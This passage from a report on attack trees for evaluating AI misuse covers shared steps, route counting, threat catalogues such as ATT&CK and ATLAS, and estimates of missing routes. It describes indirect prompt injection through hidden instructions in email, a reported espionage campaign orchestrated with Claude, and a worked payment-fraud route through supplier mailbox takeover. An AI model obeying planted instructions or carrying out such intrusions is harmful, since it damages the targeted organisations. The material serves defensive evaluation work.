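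Independence is a strong assumption here. If the weaker routes work only against companies where the best route would also have worked, perhaps because the same careless finance team handles every request, the chance of success from trying every route is 0.3. If no two routes work against the same company, the chance is 0.6. Dependence also matters at AND nodes, where the chances multiply. Murray and colleagues handle this by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous stage.

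Many attackers fall between OR and CHOICE, because they can try again but each failure sets them back. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who chooses which defence to attempt next after seeing what has worked so far. Every attempt takes time, and too many failures at one defence lock the attacker out of it. In one example, the attacker fails twice at a defence, switches to another and gets through it, then has trouble further along that route and goes back to the first defence. A third failure there locks the attacker out of it, but the attacker eventually succeeds by the other route.

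Tan and colleagues prove that, for networks made of parts joined in series or in parallel, the attacker's best strategy is a simple rule. Each available defence gets a score based on its chance of giving way, the time it takes to attempt and what lies behind it, and the attacker always attempts the one with the highest score. A computer can work out this strategy without listing every route or every plan for switching between them. This suggests that a capability test that ends at the model's first failure may understate how much the model would help a persistent attacker.

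### Steps that serve two purposes

So far each step has appeared in only one place. Many diagrams that people call attack trees don't have this property, because one action can help in several branches. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give the example of an intruder who wants to enter an office:

- Get into the office (AND)
  - Pass the turnstile (OR)
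    - Forge a badge ($100)
    - Distract the guard and jump over ($30)
  - Get through the door (OR)
    - Forge a badge ($100)
    - Follow an employee in ($80)

The bottom-up method takes the cheaper way past each obstacle and adds the two, which gives 30 + 80 = $110. But one forged badge gets the intruder past both obstacles for $100. The method misses this because it discards the badge at each OR node, before reaching the AND node where the badge would save money. Because the method may count the cost of a shared step more than once, it can overestimate the cost of the cheapest attack but never underestimate it. A defender who relies on an overestimate will feel safer than they should.

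Whether $110 is wrong depends on what the step means. Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a *multiset*, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. This gives four attacks, and the one that uses a badge at both obstacles includes two forgeries and costs $200. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat an attack as an ordinary set, in which a step either happens or doesn't. This gives only two routes, {forge a badge} for $100 and {distract the guard, follow an employee} for $110, because any other successful set contains one of these.

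If the turnstile keeps the badge, the intruder needs two badges, and the multiset gives the right cost. The analyst can avoid the confusion by wording the step more exactly. "Forge a badge that opens both the turnstile and the door" is one shared step, whereas "forge a badge for the turnstile" and "forge a badge for the door" are two.

Counting a shared step twice doesn't affect some measures. Forging a badge twice takes no more skill than forging it once, so the highest skill that the attack requires stays the same. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that, even with shared steps, the bottom-up method correctly calculates the lowest skill an attacker needs. It also works when the analyst marks each step only as possible or impossible, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether any route is open can ignore the double counting.

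Combining the routes' probabilities can give the wrong answer even in the payment tree, where no step appears twice, because routes can share a step. Step a belongs to both {a, b} and {a, c}, so these routes tend to fail together. Suppose that a has a chance of 0.5 and that b and c have chances of 0.4 each, all independent. Working up the tree, the chance of persuading staff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. Each route has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so treating the two routes as independent would give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is too high.

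Drawing a shared step as several separate steps can also hide the attacker's best plan. In another example from Tan and colleagues, an attacker has two ways in. The first takes 2.5 units of time and is certain to work. The second takes 1 unit to break through an outer defence, after which the attacker can try up to 20 inner defences, each taking 0.1 units with a one in ten chance of success. Success after time T is worth e<sup>−T</sup>, so earlier success is worth more.

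Suppose an analyst redraws the second option as 20 separate routes, each with its own outer defence. The slow way then looks best, with a value of e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 0.082. In the real network, the attacker has to break through the outer defence only once, and the best plan has a value of about 0.177, more than twice as high.

### Calculating with shared steps

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues deal with shared steps by converting the tree into a *binary decision diagram*. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about which steps the attacker completes, with the questions always in the same order. For the office, it could run like this:

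1. Does the intruder forge a badge? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the intruder distract the guard? If yes, go to question 3. If no, the attack fails.
3. Does the intruder follow an employee in? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, it fails.

No path through the flowchart includes the same question twice, so the analyst can't count the cost of the badge twice. The analyst adds a step's cost wherever the answer is yes. The two successful paths cost $100 and $110, so the correct minimum is $100. The analyst can find the ten cheapest routes, for example, with the same kind of algorithm that finds the shortest paths on a map.

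The flowchart also gives the right probability. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the intruder succeeds with the badge in half of cases and by the other route in another 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.625. The bottom-up method gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which is too low because it treats the turnstile and the door as independent.

However, the flowchart's size grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case, although in practice it is often small. The order of the questions can greatly affect its size, and finding the best order is a hard problem.

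No method is likely to avoid this difficulty completely. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard in trees with shared steps, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from the well-known hard problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false".

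Such a puzzle can be written as an attack tree. Each variable gets two basic steps, "make it true" and "make it false". The top of the tree is an AND node that requires at least one of the two steps for every variable and at least one way of meeting every condition. An attack with only n steps has to choose a single value for each of the n variables, so it exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

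Exact probabilities are even harder to calculate. If each step in the payment tree had an independent 0.5 chance of succeeding, all 128 sets of steps would be equally likely, so finding the chance of success would only require counting the successful sets. There are 103, which gives a probability of 103/128, or about 0.80. This count is easy because no step appears twice in the tree. For formulas with shared steps, *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) cites a proof that counting is #P-hard, even if the formulas use only AND and OR. Computer scientists generally believe that #P-hard problems are harder than finding a single solution to a puzzle like the one above.

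These results describe the worst case, and a hand-drawn tree will rarely come near it. According to *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026), a computer can calculate measures such as the lowest cost in a reasonable time if the diagram has a low *treewidth* (roughly, if it is close to being a true tree) and the intermediate results don't grow too large. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also recommend dividing the work. Analysts can separately solve any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest and replace it with a single value, so they need the slower methods only where steps are shared.

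### How quickly routes multiply

The number of routes follows a simple rule when no step appears twice: add at an OR node and multiply at an AND node. The payment tree has (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + 1 = 5. Trees with many alternatives under one AND node have far more. If an attack has several stages, and the attacker can complete each stage by any of three methods, the numbers are:

| Stages | Basic steps | Routes |
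|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 243 |
| 10 | 30 | 59,049 |
| 14 | 42 | 4,782,969 |

Programs that generate attack trees can face the same growth. The method in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) starts from a graph of the moves an attacker can make, removes the parts that can't lead to the target in time, and turns every remaining path into part of a tree. This reduces the work, but the number of remaining paths still grows exponentially in the worst case.

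An analyst can find the cheapest route through the 14-stage attack without listing every route, by picking the cheapest of the three methods at each stage and adding up the costs. But an evaluator who wants to argue from a model's failures that it can't reach the goal has to account for all 4.8 million routes, and the only practical way to do that is to test steps that many routes share.

The multiplication also means that missing one method can leave out many routes. If an analyst lists three methods for each stage of a ten-stage attack but overlooks a fourth at one stage, the list lacks 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 routes, a quarter of the true total.

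## Using technique catalogues to find missing branches

Overlooking one method can leave a quarter of the routes off a list, so it makes sense to look methods up instead of relying on the memory of whoever drew the tree. Technique catalogues exist for several kinds of harm. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer networks, is the best developed, and the makers of several others copied its layout.

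### How MITRE arranges ATT&CK

Many ATT&CK techniques are divided into sub-techniques. For example, the Credential Access column includes OS Credential Dumping, which means copying the credentials that an operating system stores. Its sub-techniques include reading the memory of the Windows process that handles logins and reading the password files on a Linux computer. A 2020 MITRE design paper gives an example of a procedure, in which APT28, a Russian hacking group, uses the scripting tool PowerShell to get into that Windows process and copy credentials from its memory.

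A technique can appear in several columns because one action can serve several purposes. For example, an attacker may schedule a task on someone's computer to keep their access after a restart, or to run a program with more rights than they have. The largest grid, Enterprise, covers ordinary company networks and cloud services. MITRE keeps separate grids for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

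A technique normally gets into ATT&CK because somebody has seen an attacker use it. MITRE calls this "empirical use" and works with four categories of evidence:

- **Reported:** public sources describe attackers using the technique.
- **Reported, non-public:** private sources describe attackers using it, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers probably use it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to publish. MITRE decides case by case, according to how credible the source is.
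- **Unreported:** nobody is known to have used it in an attack, though security researchers may have published it. MITRE considers how useful it is and how likely attackers are to adopt it.

The "unreported" category means that ATT&CK isn't strictly a record of past attacks, but MITRE tries to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are difficult or achieve little. This rule makes sense for defenders, who can't prepare for everything. It is less helpful to people who test AI models, since a technique may be rare only because few attackers have the necessary skill, which a model might supply.

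### Why the version matters

Version 20 of MITRE's Enterprise grid, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Version 11, from 2022, had 191 techniques. An analyst who filled in a tree from version 11 and never updated it could therefore have missed dozens of entries, so recording the version number next to the tree is useful.

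The totals are only a rough measure of how many methods MITRE knows about. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) records that the number of techniques fell from 266 to 156 when MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020. The number fell mainly because many old techniques became sub-techniques of broader ones.

MITRE also changes the tactics that form the matrix's columns. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes the largest recent change, which split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19. According to the security company Cymulate, Stealth covers blending in, for instance by disguising a malicious program as a harmless one, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking the controls themselves. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that no attacker changed their behaviour that day. But people who had labelled their work with the old tactic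 had to relabel it, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how to do so in that company's security software.

The split also affects the search for substitute routes. An attacker who can't disguise a malicious program may be able to switch off the antivirus software instead. Both methods were in one column until April 2026, but an analyst who now reads only the Stealth column will miss the second. MITRE groups techniques by its own judgement of which purposes belong together, so a substitute may be in a different column. It is safer to ask what the attacker needs at that point and read every column that could list a way to get it.

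### Reading down a column

The search itself is simple:

1. Place each basic step under the tactic that it serves.
2. Read down that column and note every technique that would leave the attackers with the same thing.
3. Drop the techniques that these attackers can't use because they lack the money or access. Keep those for which they lack only the skill.
4. Add the rest to the tree under an OR node, beside the step that they could replace.
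5. Recalculate the routes.

Take step b of the payment tree, writing a convincing supplier email. The attackers prepare the email before they contact the company, so it belongs under Resource Development, the tactic of making, buying or stealing what an operation needs. What they have at the end of the step is a request that staff will believe. The descriptions in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which lists the changes in version 19, help to show which entries in the column could produce the same result. Five of them are enough to illustrate the search:

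| Technique | What these attackers could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire Infrastructure | Register a web domain that looks like the supplier's | Treat as part of b, since a domain alone persuades nobody |
| Compromise Accounts | Take over the supplier's real mailbox and send the request from there | Add as step **h** |
| Develop Capabilities | Write malicious software | Leave out here, but consider it for steps d and e |
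| Generate Content: written | Write the supplier email | Already in the tree as b |
| Generate Content: audio-visual | Imitate an executive's voice, or appear as the executive on a live video call | The voice is step c; add the video call as step **i** |

These attackers might not manage to take over a mailbox by themselves, so step h is worth testing with the model's help.

Suppose that h costs $6,000 and i costs $5,000. If each replaces only the email, the first branch becomes a AND (b OR c OR h OR i), and the tree gains two routes, {a, h} for $10,000 and {a, i} for $9,000.

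But attackers may be able to do h without a. A supplier's mailbox contains its invoices and the names of the people who pay them, which is what the attackers wanted to learn in step a. Criminals willing to rob any company can break into a supplier first and then pick a victim from among its customers. For them, h is a complete route by itself and costs $6,000. Attackers targeting a specific company would still have to find out who supplies it.

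With h as its own route, attackers who can't do step a can succeed for $6,000, whereas in the old tree they had to pay at least $9,000. Showing that steps a, f and g were all out of reach would have closed every route in the old tree, but it leaves h open in the new one.

Some entries describe another way to carry out a step that is already in the tree. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services*, in the Reconnaissance column, covers attackers who ask an AI service to research an organisation's staff and business relationships. This is one way to do step a, so it adds no branch, but it does suggest testing how much the model finds when asked to do this research.

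### Catalogues in the making of the tree

Searching columns is a way to check a finished tree. In MATRA, their method for AI agents, Van hamme and colleagues use catalogues while they build it, in three stages:

1. They divide the harm into objectives that the attacker must achieve together.
2. They look up techniques for each objective in several catalogues, including those of MITRE and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They choose the relevant ones with the help of a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters the system, where it goes and where it can leave.
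3. They turn each technique into *attack vectors*, the specific ways of using it against this system.

In the example of the malicious customer and the OpenClaw agent, one objective is to manipulate the agent. One technique for this is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. The attack vector is a support email attachment that contains instructions written in characters humans can't see.

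The third stage adds detail that no catalogue can provide. The sandbox in that example failed to lower the risk because the program that sends the agent's messages runs outside it, which the analysts could learn only by studying the system. Van hamme and colleagues found that two further controls would lower the risk rating from "very high" to "moderate": a list of approved addresses the agent may email, and a filter for web addresses with data hidden in them.

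Even the lower rating depends on having found every way of getting the data out. The method gives each objective the value of its most likely vector, then takes the lowest of those values as the overall rating. One overlooked way of getting the data out that worked easily would return the rating to "very high".

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues limit how complete a tree can be. They argue that gaps are still easy to locate, because an analyst who hears of a new technique can see at once which objectives it serves. This should make a tree easier to update, but it doesn't help with unpublished techniques. Their paper demonstrates the method on one system and doesn't compare the result with trees that other analysts drew without catalogues, so it is hard to say how many branches the catalogues contributed.

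### What the grid leaves out

ATT&CK has no AND or OR nodes, so it doesn't show whether two techniques in the same column are alternatives or the attacker needs both. In the payment example, registering a lookalike domain and writing an email usually go together, while taking over the supplier's mailbox replaces both. The grid lists all three in one column. It also doesn't show whether h needs a. The analyst has to work that out from what the attackers have after each step.

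The columns don't form a left-to-right AND node either, because some attacks skip whole columns. An attacker who only wants to destroy data, for example, doesn't need to steal any.

Many routes also involve little or no use of a computer. The payment tree includes bribing an employee because the analyst thought of it, and a catalogue of network attacks is unlikely to list many similar routes. To find those, the analyst needs sources about the harm itself, such as the fraud examiners' tree that Shostack reproduces.

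The largest gap is methods that nobody has reported. MITRE says that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that there are fewer reports about Linux and Mac computers than about Windows. Even public incidents take time to reach the catalogue. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude and GPT models for core parts of the work. MITRE added what appears to be the same campaign in October 2026, about eight months after it ended. An analyst who reads a whole column and finds nothing new can therefore conclude that the tree includes the well-known methods, but not that it is complete.

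### A year of malicious use, mapped to ATT&CK

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, gives some idea of how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. The researchers examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and matched the summarised actions to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

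Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks:

| Technique or tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection (the former tactic Defense Evasion) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The average score was 46.8, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. A tester who chose techniques by how often attackers use them would start with writing malware and might never test lateral movement, the strongest marker of a high score. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first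 half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models. Some common methods, such as breaking out of a software container, hardly appear in it. This could be because Claude is little help with them, or because attackers don't need the help, use another model or avoid detection.

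All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. The study extracted tactics, techniques and procedures and matched them to ATT&CK, so behaviour of any other kind was unlikely to be recorded as an observation.

Guru and colleagues conclude that MITRE's catalogue has an important gap, because version 18 had no entry for autonomous orchestration, in which an AI system links the stages of an attack together by itself. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude to standard hacking tools and let it carry out most of an intrusion, including decisions about what to do next. The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts,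 the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Autonomous orchestration set the campaign apart, and Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing columns.

With orchestration, one AI system can now complete all the steps under an AND node without a skilled person to connect them. The attackers take the same steps as before, so orchestration isn't a missing OR branch in the attack tree. An evaluator who tests each step separately may find that the model can do all of them, but only a test of the complete route would show whether it can do them in sequence on a live network.

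MITRE has added AI-related entries since version 18. Version 19, which came out five weeks before the study, included Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) uses the espionage campaign as its example because the attackers had Claude document the services it discovered, the credentials it stole and the progress of the attack. The entry covers this record-keeping but not the orchestration of the attack.

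For version 20, MITRE announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the Enterprise grid. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees counts nine additions in that version, including AI prompt injection. MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention orchestration, but the entries are changing quickly, so an evaluator should check the current grid before treating orchestration as a gap.

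### Catalogues for other harms

A catalogue of fraud fits the payment tree better than ATT&CK does. MITRE published the Fight Fraud Framework (F3) in April 2026. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that ATT&CK lacked some of what fraudsters do after they get in, such as preparing accounts, manipulating transactions and turning the proceeds into usable money. F3 therefore adds two tactics, Positioning for preparation inside the victim's systems and Monetization for converting the proceeds. Its other five tactics come from ATT&CK, with definitions adapted to fraud.

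The Positioning column suggests a substitute for step f (passing the second approval). *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to account settings and transaction details in this tactic. Attackers who have got into the payment system could change a supplier's stored bank details and wait for a genuine invoice. Staff would then give both approvals themselves, and the money would go to the attackers.

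Adding this as step **j** changes the branch to (d OR e) AND (f OR j), and the whole tree now has nine routes instead of the original five: {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, i}, {h}, {d, f}, {e, f}, {d, j}, {e, j} and {g}. Step f is no longer a bottleneck for attackers inside the system. Some companies phone a supplier to confirm any change of bank details, so this check is another feature to list when the tree represents a whole class of companies.

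The Monetization column would add branches only if the goal also required the attackers to keep the money.

F3 is still immature. Its first version covers financial fraud as banks see it, so it may omit methods visible only to the company that loses the money. Bergeron and colleagues require every incident to involve some digital method, which excludes purely physical, social or paper-based fraud, and require each technique to have effects the institution can see. Cunningham and colleagues plan to add recommended countermeasures and the data sources that would help detect each technique. F3 also has a Defense Evasion tactic, which ATT&CK dropped 19 days after F3 came out, so an analyst who uses both must match the columns by hand. In its favour, F3 draws on four earlier fraud frameworks and on real incidents, and large banks helped develop it.

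ATLAS, also from MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems, though it is easy to mistake for a catalogue of attacks carried out with AI. An analyst needs it when the target uses AI, as the small business with the OpenClaw agent does. ATLAS has been public for several years, and MITRE now updates it every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies, many of them about AI agents and language models.

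Some ATLAS case studies are exercises by researchers, so a technique can have an example there without any criminal having used it. In one such exercise, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, researchers from the security company Zenity manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office AI assistant, in August 2024 by sending an email containing hidden instructions. ATLAS files the case as the hijacking of a financial transaction. If the company's accounts staff use an assistant that reads incoming email, the payment tree needs a branch for this attack. ATLAS also has a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which helps an evaluator choose whether to include everything plausible or only what attackers already do.

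DISARM applies ATT&CK's layout to influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate what people believe. Security specialists and misinformation researchers started it in 2019 under the name AMITT. One part lists what the people behind such operations do, such as creating fake personas and flooding a discussion with messages, and another lists possible responses. The European Union's diplomatic service uses it to describe foreign operations, so it is established as a vocabulary. It is less useful for judging which routes work, because an investigator can see that somebody created a thousand fake accounts but will find it much harder to learn whether anyone changed their mind. A technique's presence in DISARM is therefore little evidence that it would achieve the goal at the top of a tree.

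All these catalogues depend on incidents or realistic exercises. Successful biological attacks are so rare that a catalogue of observed techniques would be nearly empty, and evaluators in that field have instead listed the tasks an attacker would need to complete.

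## Estimating how many routes the list still lacks

An evaluator who can't prove that a tree is complete can still try to estimate how much is missing. Experiments suggest that people who know the subject will greatly underestimate how much of the danger a tree leaves out when they are shown the tree and asked.

### Trees with branches removed

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers had published in 1978, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), with detailed causes under each, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures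 belonged under each branch they saw. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

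| Group | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing branches' share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students shown a tree with the same branches missing. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems slightly harsh given that difference. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing share.

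In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance of a car failing to start. If the same is true of attack trees, leaving out routes could make the harm seem less likely.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge a cause to be likely if it comes to mind easily, and causes that aren't on the page don't.
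- **Ambiguity:** some causes fit under more than one branch, so people may count a cause from a missing branch under one that they can see.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, and separately observed which causes came to mind and how people sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity the tree's designers couldn't remove added to it. Credibility explained none of the effect. This suggests that a note saying "this tree may be incomplete" won't help much, because it doesn't bring any missing branch to mind. The students in the original experiment had read such a warning.

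Asking experts for a range instead of a single number isn't much safer. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value falls outside those ranges 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the seven ranges did.

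### How much analysts miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, measured how many threats people miss when they use Microsoft’s STRIDE method. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of the system and checks each part against a catalogue of threat trees.

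In the first two years of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked each team's list.

On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They found 31% of the threats, at 0.5 per hour, and 76% of those they listed were correct.

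Teams varied widely around the average of 36%. One team found 53 of 55 threats, while half the teams found a quarter or fewer. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, and rated the search for threats as only moderately difficult. Teams that rated it as harder tended to find more.

These students had the catalogue in front of them, so the study measured how much of a checklist they used. A threat outside the catalogue couldn't count as missed, and it would have been marked incorrect if a team had listed it. The share of all real threats that they found may therefore have been lower than 36%. Professionals might do better, but the students had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours.

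Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two categories with the most missed threats and found no threat that the teams consistently missed. If teams miss threats at random, combining the lists of two teams that each find 36% of the threats would cover 1 − 0.64<sup>2</sup> = 59% of them, and combining six such lists would cover 93%.

Combining different methods may also help. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two methods in industry, one that considers risk early and one that considers it late. Participants who considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner.

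Opdahl and Sindre's 2009 experiments with students compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse each function of a system. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* confirmed this with practitioners at their workplaces, but found that misuse cases drew more attention to threats from earlier stages of development. An evaluator with two analysts might therefore learn more by giving each a different method.

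### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many routes both have missed. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back, and later counts the marked fish in a new catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many defects their reviewers missed.

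Suppose that one analyst lists 20 routes and another, working separately, lists 15. They have 10 in common. The first analyst has therefore found 10 of the second analyst's 15 routes, or two-thirds. If those 15 are typical of all the routes, the first analyst has found two-thirds of the total, which must be about 30. In general,

estimated total = (length of one list × length of the other) / number in common

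so here it is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The combined list has 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 routes, so about 5 are missing.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Routes in common | Combined list | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With lists this short, the estimate is also very uncertain. When the lists share 10 routes, a standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 29.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 23 to 36. The analysts already have 25 routes, so they could be missing between 0 and 11.

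Even so, the students who used STRIDE could have made a rough estimate and learned that they had missed most of the threats, without knowing what the missing ones were. Two teams that each found 15 of 60 threats at random would have about 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 15 × 15 / 4 ≈ 56 threats in total.

### Why the true number is usually higher

The calculation assumes that a route on one analyst's list is no more likely than any other route to be on the second analyst's list. This is rarely true, so the calculation usually underestimates how many routes are missing.

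Suppose there are 60 routes, and a well-known catalogue contains 30 of them. Both analysts work only from the catalogue. One finds 20 of its routes and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is again 30. This matches the size of the catalogue but omits the 30 routes outside it. The estimate can also be too low if the analysts took the same course or worked on the same incidents.

Even analysts with nothing in common will both tend to find the obvious routes. Suppose that 20 of the 60 routes are obvious, and each analyst has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 40 are obscure, with a 10% chance each. On average, each analyst lists 20 routes, and about 13 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 30 routes, which implies that three or four are missing from the combined list, when about 33 actually are.

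The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one analyst concentrates on software and the other on bribery and impersonation, because their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. If the lists don't overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. But if the analysts haven't divided the work between them, it is sensible to treat the result as a minimum.

It is usually better to count missing steps than missing routes, because overlooking one step is a single oversight no matter how many routes use it. The evaluator can then calculate how many routes are missing as a result. For example, if analysts find three of the four possible steps at each of five stages, they have 75% of the steps but only 3<sup>5</sup> / 4<sup>5</sup> = 24% of the routes.

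The analysts also need to agree on what counts as the same step. If both write "phishing" but mean different steps, counting the two entries as a match makes the lists look more complete than they are.

### The chance that the next method is new

Capture-recapture needs separate lists. Testers who collect many examples of successful attacks, as in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), can instead use an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War.

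Suppose testers get an AI model to help with fraud 200 times, using 40 different methods. Twelve of the methods appear only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will use a new method is 12/200 = 6%.

We can see why by removing each success in turn and checking whether its method appears among the other 199. The method would be new in only 12 of the 200 cases, those where it appears just once.

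This doesn't show how many methods are missing, because the 6% could come from a few uncommon methods or hundreds of very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the minimum number missing, using also the number of methods that appear exactly twice. If 12 methods appear once and eight appear twice, the testers have probably missed at least 12<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 8) = 9 methods.

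Both calculations assume that future attempts resemble past ones. If all the testers are programmers, the 6% applies to the next attempt by a programmer, and a former bank clerk might quickly find a new method. The 6% also gives rare methods little weight, even though an attacker whose usual method has stopped working may look for them.

### Trees built by language models

Making several lists manually takes a lot of work. Wideł and colleagues call drawing large attack trees by hand "tedious and error-prone", but a language model can produce one in minutes.

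*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that automates most of this work. ThreatForest reads an application's source code, lists threats and draws an attack tree for each. It then matches the steps to ATT&CK techniques and suggests countermeasures. A human expert can correct the results at three points, one of which includes a question about missing threats.

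Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). A smaller program matched the steps to techniques by comparing their descriptions. As a baseline, they gave Sonnet 4.5 the same files and asked it to produce everything in a single answer.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different ATT&CK techniques | 89 | about 29 |
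| Share of ATT&CK tactics represented | 98% | 85% |
| Quality of threat descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steps matched to a defensible technique | 29% | 63% |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The comparison shows how much a model can leave out when it gives only one answer, but not how much ThreatForest left out, because Leo and colleagues didn't compare its trees with trees made by people or with a list of known attacks.

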